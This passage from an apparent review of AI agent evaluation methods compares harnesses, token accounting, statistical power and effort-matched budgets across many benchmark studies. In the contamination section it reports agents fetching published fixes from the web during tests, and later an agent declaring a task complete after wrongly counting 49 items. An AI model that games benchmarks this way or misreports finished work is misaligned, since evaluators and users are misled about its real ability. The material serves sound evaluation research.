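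The basic test treats all pairs of runs as independent, but two runs of the same task tend to have similar results. Arjmandi therefore relied mainly on the task bootstrap. A program draws 80 tasks at random from the 80 in the experiment, so some appear several times and others not at all, and calculates the average difference. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the range of the middle 95% of results is the confidence interval. Both runs of a task are included whenever it is drawn, so the method does not count repeated runs as new tasks.

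| Model and tasks | Developer's own harness | deepagents | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all 80 tasks | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| Opus 4.8, 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Opus 4.8, 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 tasks | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| GPT-5.5, 61 repository tasks | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 | −5.7 to +9.0 |
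| GPT-5.5, 19 contest tasks | 100% | 100% | 0 | none |

For Opus 4.8, the small overall difference between the harnesses is an average of two large, opposite differences. The deepagents harness did better on the repository tasks, which came from three of the company's own codebases. Anthropic's harness did better on the contest tasks, which were short, self-contained problems from programming competitions. With a different mix of tasks, either harness could have scored higher overall. When Arjmandi randomly shuffled the "repository" and "contest" labels among the tasks, a gap this large between the two groups appeared only about 0.3% of the time.

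Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, so that figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The original plan did predict that the harness effect would depend on the type of task, but there were several ways to group the tasks, and Arjmandi can no longer reconstruct how many were considered. With enough groupings, one will show a striking pattern by chance. The corrected value also depended on which tests the correction for multiple testing covered. It fell from 0.10 to 0.013 after a reviewer asked for a smaller set. Arjmandi therefore calls the pattern exploratory and proposes a new experiment with the groups fixed in advance and more than 19 contest tasks.

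### How many tasks are enough?

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For a paired comparison with one run on each side, the required number of tasks is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *δ*²

where *δ* is the difference to detect and *d* is the share of tasks on which the two configurations disagree. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate.

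Liu and Han found that the same model had different outcomes in two harnesses on about 14% of tasks. At that rate, detecting a difference of five percentage points would take 7.85 × 0.14 / 0.05² ≈ 440 tasks. Liu and Han's exact calculation gives a similar result, with 447 tasks enough to detect 5.2 points. Because the difference is squared in this formula, detecting two points would take about 2,750 tasks, more than five times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. Using the same tasks for both harnesses greatly reduces the number needed. If the model instead attempted a separate set in each harness and solved about half, detecting the five-point difference would take about 1,570 tasks per harness.

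A task set can be too small to detect any difference reliably. If two configurations disagree on only five tasks and all five favour the same one, the two-sided probability of this happening by chance is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. With 45 tasks and 14% disagreement, the configurations would disagree on only about six tasks, and Liu and Han show that no difference of any size could then be detected with 80% power.

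A generational jump is easier to detect because it is larger. If the old and new models get different results on a quarter of the tasks, about 90 tasks are enough to detect a 15-point gain. Detecting an interaction like the 8 points in the invented table would take roughly 600 tasks run in all four configurations, assuming that the model's gains in the two harnesses vary independently from task to task. An experiment can therefore have enough tasks to show that the new model is better but too few to show whether its advantage depends on the harness.

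Arjmandi originally expected to detect average differences of eight to ten points. Arjmandi then cut the repeats in the main configurations from three to two because of cost, which raised the smallest detectable difference to about 12 points.

### Showing that a difference is small

Arjmandi's results don't show that the harnesses perform equally well. The interval for Opus 4.8 includes both a ten-point lead for deepagents and a lead of more than seven points for Anthropic's harness. An experiment will often find no significant difference simply because it is small.

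An equivalence test requires evidence of similarity. The experimenter sets a margin, say five points, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. A 90% interval is standard because the test amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of that range. Arjmandi's GPT-5.5 result would pass with a margin of ten points but not five.

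The margin should depend on the decision the result will inform. A company that would switch harnesses for a three-point gain learns little from a ten-point bound. Liu and Han tightened their margin from ten points to five after running their larger set of tasks, to match what that set could detect. Tightening the margin made the test stricter, so it is less worrying than loosening it would have been, but a margin chosen in advance would have been more convincing.

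They also propose running the same setup twice in any such experiment and reporting the difference between those runs next to each difference between harnesses, which is a useful control. In their data, changing the harness altered about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same setup did.

### When the token counts are wrong

Arjmandi also compared the harnesses' cost per solved task, and published a result in August 2026 that turned out to be wrong. Most of an agent's prompt is the same from one step to the next, so providers cache the repeated part and charge less for it. Anthropic's software leaves cached tokens out of its input token count, while OpenAI's software and the library behind deepagents include them. Arjmandi's program added the cached tokens to the deepagents totals, which already included them. For a run with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them read from or written to the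 cache, the program recorded 1,950.

The August version estimated that each solved task cost 2.6 times as much in deepagents as in Anthropic's harness and 1.8 times as much as in OpenAI's. The September revision lowered these ratios to between 1.3 and 1.6 for Anthropic's harness and 1.2 for OpenAI's. The revised estimates match the spending on the OpenAI account to within 4%. On the Anthropic account, 58 runs ended without any record of their token use, and more than a quarter of the spending remains unexplained. Depending on which harness incurred that spending, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so it isn't clear whether deepagents or Anthropic's harness is cheaper with Opus 4.8.

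None of this affected the pass rates. But two harnesses can easily seem to have had different budgets when only their bookkeeping differed, and comparing their records with the bill is a simple way to check.

### Tasks chosen because of their results

Arjmandi started with 256 tasks and ran each once with Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness and once with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's. The two systems got different results on 24 tasks. All 24 went into the final set of 80, along with 28 that both had passed and 28 that both had failed. Tasks with different results made up 30% of the final set, compared with 9% of the original 256.

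The selection saves money, since tasks that everybody passes or fails provide little information. But the averages no longer describe the full collection. Because the selection rule is known, one could correct for it by giving more weight to each of the 56 other tasks, though this would widen the interval.

Building a test from the old model's failures causes a more serious distortion. Suppose an old model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and fails 50 of them. If those 50 become the new benchmark, the old model's recorded score is 0%. A new model of the same ability will solve about 25 and seem to have improved by 50 points. If the old model were rerun on those 50 tasks, it would also solve about 25.

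### Answers that the agent has seen or can look up

A model's training data may include a public task and its solution. This contamination tends to favour the newer model, because its training data usually extend to a later date. The resulting gain comes from the weights, but it will not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

Arjmandi used private company code and competition problems published after 2 March 2026, which was 30 days after the latest documented training cutoff among the models. This precaution depends on the documented cutoffs being accurate, and Arjmandi acknowledges that it cannot rule out exposure through unrecorded channels.

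Agents with internet access can also find the answer during the test. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from the web in 312 of 439 attempts, compared with 4 of 445 for agents with Claude models. The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that retrieved the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked access to everything except the model and a local copy of software packages.

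Claude models do sometimes look up answers. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro had been looked up rather than worked out. When Cursor hid the project's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the gap between the two widened from about 12 points to 19. Comparing models task by task does not solve this problem, because one model may look up answers more often than the other or make better use of them.

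### Silent updates and unequal machines

A provider can replace the model behind a name without telling its customers, so Arjmandi's software checked the version identifier that the provider returned before each stage of the experiment. Asking the model about itself was useless because DeepSeek's model gave three different training cutoffs. At one point, the check queried a different hosting company from the one serving the runs. Alternating between the two configurations, instead of finishing one before starting the other, also helps because a change in the service would then affect both.

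Hardware can affect a model's score even when the harness stays the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment in which the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the same harness with six different settings for computing resources. The model scored six percentage points higher with no resource limit than when the benchmark's resource specifications were strictly enforced.

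As resources increased to about three times the specified amount, fewer runs crashed, but the score barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost four points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was solving tasks that it could not have solved before, when it lacked the memory to install large software packages and run demanding tests. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by only 1.54 points.

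Giving both models identical machines removes only part of this problem, because a shared memory limit can still influence which model wins. On one statistical task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages and ran out of memory under a tight limit, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and had no trouble. Anthropic recommends setting limits high enough to prevent accidental crashes and checking that scores at the lower and upper limits differ by no more than chance would explain. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below three points until test conditions are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has adopted this calibration method and gives every task eight hours, a limit that the leading models rarely or never reach.

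## How far do scores move when only the harness changes?

In published results, changing only the harness moves scores by anywhere from less than one percentage point to 39. Zhang and colleagues call the harness the binding constraint on agent performance in long tasks. Liu and Han take the opposing view in *What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly*. Both sides have data, mostly from coding.

### Large gaps

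In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks of everyday office and software work. A program inspects the finished files and gives partial credit for each correct part. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose, both open-source harnesses.

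Part of the reason is that Qwen kept trying to call a file-reading tool that OpenCode has and Goose lacks. Other models in Goose read the files through the command line instead. On some tasks, Qwen also reached the right decisions in Goose but never wrote them into a plan or a file. Two of the other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash, got their highest scores in Goose, so the 39 points come from the interaction between Qwen and Goose rather than from a general weakness in Goose.

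*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 350 software repairs in seven general-purpose harnesses, the kind people also use for office chores and web browsing. The gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 points with both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Liu and Han cite larger figures for both benchmarks, from earlier versions. In those, scores varied by 23.8 points across six harnesses on one benchmark and by 27.4 points across five on the other. In the revised *Harness-Bench*, the seven harnesses' averages over all models and tasks range only from 59.7 to 66.3.

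*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on general assistant tasks, with three attempts at each question. One harness was ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

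The 28-point gap excludes runs interrupted by a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had a browser instead of web search and no text editor, so the difference in tools may account for much of the gap. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, and with Opus they outscored the simple loop by almost the same amount.

But scores could differ even when the tools were identical. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% of the harder questions correctly when it wrote the plan in advance and 75% with the three roles. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did worst with the advance plan, scoring 23% on the easier questions.

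Leading models show large gaps on other tasks too. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of the tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. Opus may have done better in Claude Code partly because Anthropic makes both. *OfficePrism* (2026) reports a median gap of 8.6 points across five harnesses on office tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-5's scores on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard range from 33.9% to 49.6% depending on the harness. But different teams submitted those results, so other settings may have differed too.

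### Small gaps

Liu and Han compared three coding harnesses as their makers release them. Claude Code and OpenCode have long system prompts, automatic compaction, and tools for reading and editing files. mini-SWE-agent has a single tool for running shell commands and never shortens the conversation. Seven models attempted the 45 tasks of SWE-bench Verified that annotators had rated hardest, and four of them also attempted 447 of the benchmark's other tasks.

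On the larger set, four models and three pairs of harnesses give 12 comparisons. In eight of them, the data ruled out a difference of more than five points in either direction. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This close result is informative because Claude Code sends the most text with each request and mini-SWE-agent sends the least.

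Liu and Han also counted how many tasks switched between pass and fail from one run to another. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% switched when nothing was changed, 13% when the harness was swapped, and 26% when the model was swapped. This count does not distinguish gains from losses. If 13% of the tasks all went from pass to fail, the score would drop by 13 points, but changes in both directions would mostly cancel out. The limits on the pass rates are therefore stronger evidence than the matching 13%.

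Two harnesses were each run twice on the same tasks to see whether one could reliably solve tasks that the other couldn't. They disagreed in both runs on 12 tasks. The same harness succeeded both times on five of these tasks, and the successful harness changed on the other seven. Coin tosses would produce about the same split, although 12 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate advantage.

An exception was Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, where OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. OpenCode limited each response to 32,000 tokens and did not ask the model to continue when a response was cut off. This ended 34 of its attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code's responses also hit a limit in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This suggests, but does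 not prove, that the limit contributed to the gap.

In Yao and colleagues' experiment, OpenCode was the best of seven harnesses for this model. They set the response limit to the maximum each model supports, which may be why the deficit did not appear, but the tasks also differed.

The other exception goes the opposite way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than two points apart.

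DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash directly replaces DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so Liu and Han's data include a comparison of a model with its predecessor in three harnesses. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks each model passed in each run.

| Harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 21, 23 | 24, 23 | +1.5 tasks |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 21, 20 | −1.5 tasks |
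| OpenCode | 19 | 27, 27 | +8 tasks |

The new model scored almost 18 points higher than the old one in OpenCode but slightly lower in mini-SWE-agent. Reruns changed the number of solved tasks by up to three, so only the OpenCode difference is distinguishable from chance, though the old model ran there only once.

The difference between two Claude generations was much smaller. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 passed 36, 35 and 35 of the 45 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36. The newer model gained one task on average, although its runs also used a slightly newer release of Claude Code. Every configuration had failed the same eight tasks in the first round of runs, so the test had little room to show an improvement and can't measure how much better Opus 5.5 is on harder work.

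Other teams have found small gaps as well. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, scores differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, and the 95% interval for the largest difference was −18 to 0. They also gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, which removes one of the usual differences between harnesses.

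METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with about 50% reliability. It mostly uses two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step. METR tested whether the model developers' own products, Claude Code and Codex, would do better. When it repeatedly resampled the results at random, Claude Code beat ReAct with Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe with GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

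Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage because people normally supervise them. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. A small token budget was a less likely explanation, since raising Opus's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. METR's result makes it unlikely that Claude Code and Codex have a very large advantage on its tasks, but it doesn't establish that the harnesses are equal.

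Harnesses also change over time. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, 2026) kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of one coding harness. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls without a matching gain in quality. Programmers regularly complain of worse results after a harness update and consistently blame the model. The 35 releases may not cover much time, because popular harnesses can have more than two releases a day.

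Liu and Han tested a longer interval by running Opus 5 in a Claude Code release a year older than the current one. It passed 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the current release. The old release cost less than half as much per task, mainly because it did not turn on extended reasoning by default. This was a single run, but it gives no sign that a year of Claude Code updates raised Opus 5's pass rate much on these tasks.

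### Gaps that chance can produce

Chance alone creates a gap between the best and worst scores of several equally good harnesses, and on average the gap grows with the number of harnesses. The highest and lowest of seven random draws from a bell curve are, on average, about 2.7 standard deviations apart. With the 1.5-point standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 tasks, the best and worst of seven identical harnesses would appear to differ by about four points. On 274 tasks, where chance matters more, the gap would be about 5.5 points.

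Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness once on 274 tasks, and the gaps for nine of their models were 5.0 to 9.5 points. Their scores include partial credit, so chance variation may be different, but some of these gaps could be mostly noise. They also picked the best harness for each model on one part of the tasks and tested those choices on the rest. This changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points compared with using one harness for every model.

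In the same check, choosing a harness for each model did raise the share of tasks with full credit, by about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. Average scores can understate how much the harness matters to a buyer who needs finished work. GLM-5.3 averaged 70.3 in OpenCode and 68.6 in Codex, but it completed 35.8% of the tasks perfectly in OpenCode and only 22.3% in Codex.

Some harnesses are also consistently worse than others. One of them, Nanobot, gave the lowest score for six of the ten models, which would be very unlikely by chance.

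Chance explains even less of Zheng and colleagues' results. They ran all 350 tasks three times in each configuration, so seven identical harnesses should differ by only about three points, but the gaps they found were 10 and 24 points.

A difference between harnesses can also appear in one run but not another. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Liu and Han's larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference after correcting for testing three pairs. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

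### Poor connections and full context windows

To run a coding benchmark, a general-purpose harness needs an adapter, software that gives it the task and collects the answer. Zheng and colleagues tested GLM 5.1 in the OpenClaw harness with two different adapters. The simple adapter required the model to write its changes as a patch, a text file in a strict format with exact line numbers. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly, then generated the patch from those edits. The pass rate was 19.3% with the simple adapter and 71.2% with the full one. In the earlier version, the figures were 19.1% and 73.4%.

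With the simple adapter, the test program could not apply 69% of the patches because of formatting faults. The model may have found many of the right repairs, but they were never tested. These 52 points therefore reveal almost nothing about how well OpenClaw manages a coding task. A less obvious fault in one adapter could still create a gap of several points between harnesses, and readers could not detect it from a results table.

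A full context window can have a similar effect. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested two versions of one harness with a Qwen3.6 model. The basic version keeps the whole conversation and stops when the conversation no longer fits in the window. The managed version starts shortening old tool results once the window is half full, keeps the four newest in full, and prompts the model to try something else when it repeats a failing command. Lewis ran both versions on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified at three window sizes.

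| Context window | Solved, basic version | Solved, managed version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

The managed version solved two-thirds more tasks in the smallest window, but the advantage disappeared in the largest, where almost no run filled the window. Three other models also did better with the managed version in the smallest window. One of them, Devstral, solved 53 tasks with it, up from 22.

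The basic version is a weak baseline, because many commercial harnesses already compact long conversations. The managed version also used more tokens. In the smallest window, it used 80.7 million prompt tokens and the basic one used 37.8 million, because the basic runs often stopped early. The gain of 29 tasks therefore reflects extra effort as well as the harness. Each version had one run per task, but chance is unlikely to explain the result, because 34 tasks were solved only by the managed version and 5 only by the basic one.

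Context management matters much less when the window is large. Liu and Han's Qwen models had windows of about 131,000 tokens. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent still ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hard tasks, but the other harnesses solved only three of those 11. Lewis's 29 tasks are therefore compatible with the small differences that Liu and Han found.

### Which harnesses and which models?

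Both of the main coding studies tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its scores varied by 10.2 points across harnesses in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but by less than two points on Liu and Han's larger set of tasks. The studies differed in both tasks and harnesses. Zheng and colleagues used tasks in eight programming languages, and GenericAgent, a small harness designed to save tokens, always had the lowest score in their experiment. Liu and Han used three established coding tools.

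Without GenericAgent and its modified version, Meta-Harness, the gaps fall from 10.2 to 4.4 points for GLM 5.1, from 10.2 to 5.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and from 24.3 to 10.3 for Qwen 3.6-flash. The gaps for GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are then much closer to Liu and Han's results.

GLM-5.1's scores varied by less than one point across four harnesses in *PolyWorkBench*. They varied more in Zheng and colleagues' study because it included some worse harnesses. With the two harnesses used in both studies, Hermes and OpenClaw, the model's scores were within one point of each other on *PolyWorkBench* and within two points on Zheng and colleagues' coding tasks.

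The choice of models and harnesses affects shares of variance even more. The table below applies Wang and colleagues' method to Zheng and colleagues' published scores three times, leaving out different rows or columns. The interaction makes up the rest of the variance.

| Scores included | Model's share | Harness's share |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, seven harnesses | 77% | 18% |
| Without GenericAgent and Meta-Harness | 92% | 6% |
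| Without Qwen 3.6-flash | 64% | 34% |

The harness's share of the variance ranges from 6% to 34% depending on which systems are in the table, although every score stays the same. The effect of a particular swap does not depend on the other systems, so moving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from GenericAgent to Hermes adds 10.2 points whether or not anyone also tested Qwen. A developer who wants to explain why a new product beats an old one needs the causal effect of switching from the actual old harness to the new one. The variance share describes the spread of scores in one collection of systems.

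Researchers disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5.0. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of difficult professional tasks, reports a larger effect from the model. Scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness, compared with 4.9 points across five harnesses with GPT-5.5 and 7.2 across three with Claude Opus 4.7.

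The 16.8 points are not directly comparable with the other two figures, because the scores of twelve models will usually span a wider range than those of three or five harnesses. If the scores follow a bell curve, twelve will span about 1.4 times as much as five and 1.9 times as much as three. After this adjustment, the models vary about 2.4 times as much as GPT-5.5's harnesses, but only 1.2 times as much as Opus 4.7's. Small gaps in points also matter more because the scores are low. Opus 4.7 solved over 50% more tasks in its best harness (20.4%) than in its worst (13.2%).

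The twelve models also ranged from weak to strong and came from several companies. A new model and its predecessor may be much closer in ability, so a difference of five or seven points between harnesses could be a large part of the difference between their scores.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses a regression to adjust for differences in benchmark difficulty and finds that the range across models is 5.2 times the range across harnesses. The regression assumes that a harness adds the same number of points to every model, so it partly averages out an effect like that of OpenCode, which helps one model and hurts another.

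Averages over benchmarks can hide the effects of changing the harness. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), one of the Kimi models did worse than its baseline in Codex on a set of software repairs but better on another benchmark.

### The cost of a harness

Two harnesses with the same pass rate can differ greatly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han found that a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

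Token use depends on the length of the instructions and tool descriptions sent with each request, how much of the conversation the harness keeps, and the number of steps. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions came to about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's to 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's to 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step resent a longer conversation.

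Spending more does not reliably improve results. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Yao and colleagues found that Nanobot cost almost three times as much per task as OpenClaw but completed fewer tasks perfectly (24.8% against 31.0%). In other cases, the weaker harness also spent less. Of the seven harnesses Zheng and colleagues tested, GenericAgent was the cheapest with every model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running all 350 tasks cost $12 in GenericAgent and $36 in Hermes, which scored 10 points higher. We can't tell from these totals how GenericAgent would have scored with three times the budget.

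Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Much of this gap is probably due to differences in how tokens were counted. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, their figures imply fewer than 800 tokens per turn in Goose, which seems low because a request normally includes the instructions and the conversation so far. Vats and Golev also list token accounting among the likely causes. Yao and colleagues, who included cached tokens and calculated costs from each provider's prices, found that OpenCode used only about 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose and cost slightly less.

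Gundlach and colleagues disagree with researchers who look only at pass rates partly because they also consider cost. Their data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes accuracy and cost figures for 18 models on eight benchmarks in fields such as programming, science and web browsing. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general harness to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

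To compare the importance of models and harnesses, the researchers first predicted each score from its cost and benchmark. They then added the identity of either the model or the harness, and adding the harness improved the prediction more. This comparison tests which choice matters more at a given cost, so a harness that wastes tokens does badly even if its pass rate is as high as any other's. The method may also understate the importance of the model, because better models often cost more, so the cost variable already captures part of their advantage.

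Most harnesses on the leaderboard appear on only one benchmark, and nearly all the comparisons use the same general harness as the baseline. A better baseline would have made the specialised harnesses look less impressive. This result and Liu and Han's are compatible, because a harness can greatly change the cost of a solved task while barely changing how many tasks an agent solves without a tight budget.

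### Which disagreements remain?

Researchers still disagree about whether better models depend less on their harness. Yao and colleagues found that the scores of models with higher averages varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across ten models. Starace predicted the same before collecting data. The prediction held for the three Claude models on the easier questions once interrupted runs were excluded. On the harder questions, however, Opus gained the most from the planning harnesses. In *PolyWorkBench*, Opus 4.8's scores also varied far more between harnesses than GLM-5.1's.

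If newer models are less sensitive to the harness, an old harness will hold them back less, and almost any competent harness will give a similar estimate of their improvement. If they are more sensitive, the estimate will depend increasingly on which harness is used. The existing studies cover too few models, and their tasks and harnesses vary too much, to show whether sensitivity is rising or falling.

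We also don't know how far the small gaps in coding extend to other work. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and ruled out a difference of more than two points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. Those results cover one model and three harnesses. In PolyWorkBench, Opus 4.8's scores with Claude Code and Codex differed by 22.5 points, although Arjmandi found almost no overall difference between Claude Code and a neutral harness for the same model on coding tasks. Liu and Han's results don't explain the 22.5-point gap, which could come from the multilingual work, a poor match between Opus and Codex, or a fault in how Codex was connected to the benchmark.

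Some real harness effects have no known cause, even within coding. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode's 14-point lead over mini-SWE-agent appeared in both runs of the 45 hardest tasks and almost disappeared on the other tasks. Mini-SWE-agent did slightly better than OpenCode on those 45 tasks with five of the other six models, so the lead does not seem to be explained simply by harder tasks giving a harness more opportunity to help.

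## What does it mean to give two models equal effort?

In an effort-matched comparison, both models get the same budget on a stated measure, such as tokens, turns, attempts, time, money or human labour. A budget that is equal on one measure is usually unequal on the others, and the choice of measure can change which model wins.

Suppose an old model and a new one attempt the same tasks in the same harness. The old model costs $2 and takes 20 minutes per million tokens. The new one costs $10 and takes 10 minutes. The old model solves 40% of the tasks with 1 million tokens per task and 55% with 5 million. The new model solves 50% with 1 million and 57% with 2 million.

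| Budget per task | Old model | New model | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 40% | 50% | New, by 10 points |
| $10 | 55% (5 million tokens) | 50% (1 million tokens) | Old, by 5 points |
| 20 minutes | 40% (1 million tokens) | 57% (2 million tokens) | New, by 17 points |

Human labour can also change which model is cheaper. With 1 million tokens per attempt, a solved task costs $5 with the old model ($2 per attempt / 0.40 success rate) and $20 with the new one ($10 / 0.50). If an engineer also spends an hour checking each attempt, at $60 an hour, the costs rise to $155 and $140, and the new model becomes cheaper because the engineer checks fewer failures per solved task.

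Real models trade places in the same way. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave models 160 accounting tasks and scored the share of grading criteria each answer met. With a cap of 5 million tokens, Claude Fable 5 led Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 by 56.4% to 52.6%. With a cap of $1 per task, Muse Spark scored 47.2% and Fable 11.8%, because Fable's high price left it very few tokens. With a cap of $50, Fable led again, by 55.2% to 51.9%, but it spent an average of $32.36 per run, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark.

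### What each unit measures

Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) show in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that the number of tokens in a passage varies between models and between kinds of text. In the comparison in *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), the least efficient tokenizer needs 1.22 times as many tokens as the most efficient for the same English passage. The ratio is more than five for Tamil and Khmer but only 1.09 to 1.21 for programming languages, so differences between tokenizers are a minor problem in most coding comparisons.

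Whether two models get equal effort depends on which tokens the evaluator counts. Cached tokens cost much less than new ones, so two runs with similar token totals can differ several-fold in dollar cost, as *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) points out.

Measuring effort in dollars weights each kind of token by its price, but the weights change whenever a provider changes its prices. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) deals with this by recalculating the cost of every run from its token logs with one price sheet. This is especially useful for comparing model generations, since the old model's published costs may be based on old prices. Dollar totals can also leave out many costs. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), which tested security agents, counted model tokens and paid lookups but not servers, storage or the time of the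 analysts who would review the work.

When a limit on turns, meaning single calls to the model, is raised, the number of tokens a model can use may rise much faster. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, converted the usual turn limits on SWE-Bench Pro into tokens. A limit of 50 turns came to about 473,000 tokens and one of 250 turns to about 16 million, so five times the turns meant 34 times the tokens. Most of this increase comes from resending the conversation on every turn. If each turn adds the same amount of text and resends everything before it, the total grows with the square of the number of turns, so five times the turns would use 25 times the tokens.

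Wall-clock time depends on both the model's speed and delays in the grading program and other software. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) adds that several agents working in parallel can use more computation in an hour than one agent can.

Even when two models get the same number of attempts, the gap between their scores can depend on how many attempts must succeed. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each made three attempts at a set of general tasks. Opus 4.8 leads by 10.5 points (91.3% against 80.8%) if one success in three is enough, but by 4.4 points (75.2% against 70.8%) if all three attempts must succeed.

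Human work is the hardest kind of effort to match, because engineers may have spent weeks tuning prompts for one model and none for the other. To avoid this, McFadyen and colleagues used only simple, general methods and tuned nothing to a particular benchmark. That treats the models alike, but the models' scores are not the best that skilled people could get.

Two models with the same allowance may also use very different amounts of it. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to build a cheap program that could do a job in their place. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent declared the task complete on its own. One agent thought its workload of millions of items contained only 49, delivered 49 answers, and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Some of the agents that ran out of tokens improved substantially when the experimenters let them continue. When attributing a gain,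 it usually makes more sense to match the allowance than the amount used, because stopping too early is one way a model can be worse.

### Capability curves

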